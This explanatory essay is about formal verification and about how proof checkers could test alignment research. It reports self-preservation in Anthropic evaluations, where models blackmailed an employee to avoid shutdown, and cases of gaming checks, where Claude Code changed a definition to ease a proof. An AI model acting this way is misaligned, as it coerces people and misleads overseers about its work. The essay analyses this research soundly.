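The program pays the amount the agent requests or the limit, whichever is smaller. The theorem is that it never pays more than the limit, whatever the agent requests, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is badly trained or dishonest. But the theorem only covers single payments. An agent that makes ten requests can collect ten times the limit, so if the owner wanted a daily limit, the proof is about the wrong specification.

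Proofs about full-sized programs used to be extremely expensive. seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years to verify and needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* (2025) that engineers in industry rarely used such methods, even for medical devices and aircraft. He predicted that AI would make them mainstream. De Moura also argued, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), that cost had always been the obstacle and that AI was removing it.

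Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and verifies the code by translating it into Lean. A June 2026 presentation on Lean's website quotes Son Ho, who works on the project: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Amazon already uses software developed in Lean to add random noise to data so that nobody can identify individuals. A separate program turns that Lean code into the version that runs, so users have to trust this program as well.

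AI can also do most of the verification work itself. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) describes a system that studies existing code, writes specifications for it and proves them in Lean, with almost no human labour. It produced more than 1,200 theorems about three programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of its value than the number of theorems, because a system that chooses its own specifications can choose easy ones. In *lf-lean*, the company Theorem Labs reports that its method was 350 times as fast as verification by hand on a project that translated material from Rocq into Lean.

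These figures come from people who build or promote the tools. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026), Yao is more cautious, writing that verified code is still expensive enough that developers rarely use it in production. AI has clearly made the proofs cheaper, but someone still has to decide what to prove. A reader's comment on John D. Cook's blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) identifies that decision as the expensive part for uses such as security policies and contracts that run as software.

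How hard it is to state what should be proved depends on the program. Clawdbytes' *When AI Writes the Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof that decompressing a file compressed with zlib, a widely used data compression format, always returns the original. That theorem takes one line to state and covers most of what users want. Nobody has a comparable statement for an agent that manages someone's email, because whether it should send a message can depend on who will read it and what the user would have wanted.

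## What can proof checking offer the parts of alignment research that are not theorems?

Developers mostly find out how an AI agent behaves by testing it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a project at Anthropic that relied on such testing. Anthropic had tested its Claude models in fictional scenarios that tempt an AI system to do harm. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports blackmail rates of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and zero for models from Haiku 4.5 onwards.

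To learn which kinds of training help, Kutasov and colleagues retrained older models. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The average rate fell from 22% to 15% after training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists similar temptations. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its values, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of such transcripts brought it to about 1%. A much smaller set of "difficult advice" conversations, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, worked equally well.

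### Sorting one paper's claims

Counted one way, the paper makes 24 main claims.

| Kind | Number | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 3 | What the misalignment rate averages; what counts as difficult advice; which responses count as aligned |
| Deduction | 2 | The models could not have known the tests; gaps in safety training were the main cause of the bad behaviour |
| Calculation | 3 | Advice data is 28 times as efficient; one rewriting step cuts the rate 19-fold; documents and stories about good AI behaviour cut it by more than a factor of 3 |
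| Measurement | 10 | Rates of 15%, 3% and 1% after training on similar scenarios; a similarly low rate after advice training; 19% without the rewriting step; blackmail down from 65% to 19% after training on documents and stories; the best score on a broader assessment after advice training; lower rates when the AI in the scenario is called Claude; gains that last through later training; faster gains with more varied training |
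| Interpretation | 6 | Reasons teach more than examples; advice training carries over to more situations; models fall back on ideas about AI from fiction; they partly absorb Anthropic's principles instead of memorising them; diverse data makes good behaviour carry over; the methods should keep working on future models |

About two-fifths of the claims on the list are measurements, and a quarter are interpretations. About a fifth are deductions and calculations, which a proof checker could settle once someone supplied their inputs. These proportions describe one paper, and another reader might classify its claims differently. A paper on the theory of debate would contain far more deductions.

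A proof checker can make sure that every claim uses the same definition. For example, the broader assessment in the paper was an older version of Anthropic's automated test. In a formal version, the old and new tests would be different objects, so nobody could mix their scores by accident. Further tests would have to show whether the three scenarios represent misbehaviour in general.

Deductions often omit a premise. Kutasov and colleagues write that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 could not have been aware of the blackmail scenario, because their pretraining (the first stage, on huge amounts of text) ended before Anthropic published it. This follows only if the models had no other way to learn about it, and a proof checker would reject the deduction without that premise. The premise is less secure for the finished version of Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic scenarios built like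 the tests, though not on the tests themselves.

Training on similar scenarios took 85 million tokens and advice training took 3 million, a ratio of about 28. The 19-fold reduction compares a rate of 19% without the rewriting step to about 1% with it. The paper's introduction gives the rate after advice training as zero, which is inconsistent with a 19-fold reduction but is probably a rounded figure. A rate reported as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the reduction could be anywhere from 13-fold to 38-fold.

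A checker cannot confirm what a model did in an experiment, but it can check the program that analyses the results. *StatWhy* (2024) presents a tool that uses proof to check whether a programmer has correctly stated what a statistical test requires and how to interpret its result. For instance, many tests require data from a normal distribution. The tool checks that the program states this requirement, but the researcher still has to find out whether the data meet it.

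Perfect scores need similar care. Suppose a model is tempted to misbehave in 1,000 independent runs and never does. A model that misbehaves 0.3% of the time would still get this result with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the perfect score does not rule out that rate. A proof assistant could confirm this arithmetic, but not that the runs were independent or that real situations resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of 0% does not guarantee safety in other situations.

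Interpretations of experimental results need to be tested with new experiments. For example, the claim that reasons teach more than examples rests on comparing transcripts with and without a discussion of values, but the two sets may also differ in length or tone. Researchers could test the claim by training on equally long explanations that have nothing to do with values.

### An argument with three premises

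The paper's main causal argument works by elimination. Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of the blackmail. Anthropic's training might have rewarded bad behaviour by mistake, training for other abilities might have had side effects, or safety training might have left gaps. They rejected the first two explanations and concluded that gaps were largely responsible. In Lean, a simplified version looks like this:

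```
theorem cause_is_gaps (Rewards SideEffects Gaps : Prop)
    (h1 : Rewards ∨ SideEffects ∨ Gaps)
    (h2 : ¬ Rewards)
    (h3 : ¬ SideEffects) :
    Gaps := by
  rcases h1 with a | b | c
  · exact absurd a h2
  · exact absurd b h3
  · exact c
```

The sign `∨` means "or" and `¬` means "not". Premise `h1` is that at least one of the three causes was at work, and `h2` and `h3` rule out two of them. The proof takes the causes one at a time. The first two each contradict a premise, and the third is the conclusion.

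Lean accepts the proof. If the author deletes `h3`, the proof fails at the second case, because nothing rules out side effects. Adding a fourth possible cause to `h1` also breaks it.

Each of the three statements about causes can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Only one combination makes all the premises true, and in that one `Gaps` is true. So if the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, and anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. The probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If those are 10%, 5% and 20%, the conclusion is at least 65% likely. Adding uncertain premises weakens this guarantee. If an argument has 20 independent premises and each is 95% likely, the probability that all of them are true is only 36%.

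Some of these premises are better supported than others. Kutasov and colleagues introduce their causes as "a few plausible hypotheses", so `h1` may leave out a cause. Anthropic's shorter account lists only two. The evidence for `h3` is indirect. When the researchers continued training with rewards, behaviour kept improving, but they used a smaller model and only training environments meant to make it harmless. The result is therefore little evidence about the side effects of training for other abilities, such as coding. A more direct test would train two copies of a model, one with environments for those other abilities and one without, and compare how often they blackmail.

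The formal version also shows that the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's. Several causes can act together, so the theorem establishes only that gaps played a part. Showing that gaps were "largely" responsible would require premises about how much each cause contributed.

Lean provides none of this scrutiny. The kernel treats `Gaps` as just a name, so the same proof would work whatever it stood for. `#print axioms` doesn't list the premises either, because it lists only declared axioms and the premises are part of the theorem's statement. A reader who ran the command without reading the statement might think that the argument assumed nothing.

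### What carries over from a checked library

In Lean, people can settle the statement of a theorem before anyone looks for a proof. Before running an experiment, researchers can likewise record the model, the version of each test, the number of runs and the result that would count as success. This matters more when AI agents do the work. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a project page on the funding website Manifund, reports that Claude Code occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Similarly, an agent that can choose an experiment's success threshold after seeing the results could choose one that the results already meet.

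Assumptions can also be included in the definitions of the objects they describe. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) gives a small example in which the Lean definition of a particle includes a proof that its mass is positive. Anyone applying a theorem about particles to a particular object must first prove that the object's mass is positive. Similarly, a conclusion about an AI model might include a record of which version people tested and under what conditions.

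*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a project whose build fails if the axioms behind any of its 56 declarations change. The project has a separate named definition for one further assumption, that an outside report of a player's intentions is truthful. It also includes an example that violates this assumption, which proves that the assumption isn't automatically true.

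Ordinary software can rerun an analysis when its inputs change, without a proof assistant. If someone corrected the 1% in the paper on Claude, such code would immediately update the 19-fold reduction. Lean can recheck a library in minutes, but after a change to an AI model, people have to repeat the experiments to get new measurements, and the results may vary by chance.

### A physics argument without a proof

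*Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to formalize an argument that nobody can prove. Its subject is the Seiberg–Witten solution, an exact description of how a certain quantum theory behaves at low energies. Physicists trust the solution completely, but proving it rigorously would first require a rigorous construction of the theory, which is far out of reach.

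Douglas wrote the physics as eight named hypotheses. Lean then checked a proof that, in the simplest case, only one solution is compatible with them, apart from equivalent descriptions of it. The formal development also assumes five classical mathematical theorems as axioms. According to Reservoir's *seiberg-witten* page, the project records the axioms behind each theorem. The physical hypotheses are in the theorems' statements, as in the example about Claude.

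Several hypotheses turned out to say nothing. One concerned a function F that determines the theory. In the simplest case, it required F to be a known part F₀ plus a series of corrections,

F = F₀ + c₁Λ⁴ + c₂Λ⁸ + …

where Λ sets the energy scale. This looks like a restriction, but any F at all satisfies it. One can choose c₁ = (F − F₀)/Λ⁴ and set the other coefficients to 0. Douglas repaired the hypothesis by also requiring each coefficient to change in a fixed way when its variable is rescaled. He recommends asking, whenever a hypothesis says that something exists, what stops people from constructing it to fit.

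Alignment researchers can also make the mistake of building their conclusion into a definition. Suppose a study defines "absorbing" a set of principles as whatever change makes a model blackmail less. Any training that reduced blackmail would then show, by definition, that the model had absorbed the principles. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by comparing results from separate tests, and found that models that remembered Anthropic's principles better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less.

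Formalization also exposed a confusion. Textbooks mention a symmetry that, in the simplest case, should return to its starting point after four steps. Douglas found that it returns after two when it acts on the quantities in his theorem. He noticed this only because he tried to verify the hypothesis.

The kernel accepts assumptions that have no content, so it did not find the empty hypotheses. Douglas relied on outside reviewers, AI reviewers and 278 numerical checks. One set of proposed axioms passed 62 checks at 40-digit precision, but an AI reviewer still found three gaps in it. Physicists also have independent calculations that agree with the Seiberg–Witten solution. Few premises in alignment research have similar support.

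### Safety cases with a formal skeleton

Engineers have tried something similar with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers have begun to adopt them.

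In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) formalized a small example about a control system. Its main rule is that the system is safe if it handles every hazard on a complete list. People have to judge whether the list is complete, so Rushby recorded their judgement as a premise, `good_doc(hazard_doc)`, which means that reviewers consider the hazard analysis adequate. The proof assistant PVS checked the argument in seconds and listed every such approval the argument depended on.

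Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, translated a safety case for a drone into logical rules. Their program tries to derive the main claim from the evidence and reports contradictions and unanswered objections. It can detect, for example, that the case mentions a security assessment but never records that anyone completed it. The program takes the evidence as fact, so it would accept a false test report.

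A safety case can also contain a full proof about software. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019) includes one for Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room. Isabelle checked that a formal model of the system meets a formal security requirement. Informal arguments have to show that the model matches the real system and that the formal requirement matches the written one. A later version, *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020), marks this validation as an assumption.

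Work on safety cases for advanced AI has not got as far. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes that every deductive step should be logically valid and that every other step should reach a level of probability fixed in advance. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for an AI system that writes code and merges it into a company's software. For now, the case only has to be capable of becoming logically valid. It also has a rule much like a library's rebuild. If the company replaces the underlying model, even Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.6, the system may not merge code until people have validated it again.

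### Does formal structure clarify or mislead?

Douglas argues that formal structure is especially useful for work by AI systems. He thinks they typically err by inventing an assumption and presenting it as if they had derived it, and a formal proof requires every assumption to be stated. Rushby adds that once a machine has checked the logic, reviewers can concentrate on the evidence. Theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in arguments of his that he had considered obvious.

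In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that formalizing safety arguments brings enough benefit to justify the effort. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalizing these or similar arguments, and found no substantial evidence in any of them that doing so helps. His best-known example takes three lines of code. Banks are next to rivers, the Desert Bank is a bank, and whatever is true of banks in this respect is true of each bank. A computer validly concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river, because the code doesn't distinguish the two meanings of "bank".

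The word "aligned" could cause the same trouble. Someone could argue that a model is aligned because it resists temptation in three tests, that aligned models are safe to release, and that this model is therefore safe to release. Kutasov and colleagues do not argue this way, but a proof checker would accept a formal version that used one name for both passing the tests and acting as intended. If the author used two names, such as `PassesTests` and `ActsAsIntended`, the checker would reject the proof until someone added the premise that the first implies the second. Checking exposes the missing premise only if the author has already separated the two meanings.

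Evidence from real safety cases supports Graydon. An earlier study of three cases found 45 mistakes in reasoning, including 16 uses of the wrong reasons and 10 uses of ambiguous language. None of the mistakes was purely formal, so a proof checker alone would not have caught them. Each of the two reviewers also missed mistakes that the other found, which suggests that human review needs help, though not necessarily from a proof checker. Three cases are a small sample, and none of their authors had tried to write the argument formally, which might have made them notice some of the mistakes.

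Formal notation also excludes many of the managers, operators and safety assessors who use safety cases, because they can't read it. A supporter of formalization warns on Manifund's page that having Lean somewhere in a project "does not protect you from slop". Authors can reduce the risk by printing the premises in ordinary language beside the conclusion, with the evidence for each one. Readers of the argument about Claude would then see that the evidence about side effects comes from a smaller model and a narrower kind of training.

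Rushby and Graydon agree that experiments should settle the matter. Graydon suggests giving volunteers formal and informal versions of the same argument, then measuring how quickly they read each version, how well they understand it and which mistakes they miss. The volunteers should include the managers and engineers who would have to use such arguments.
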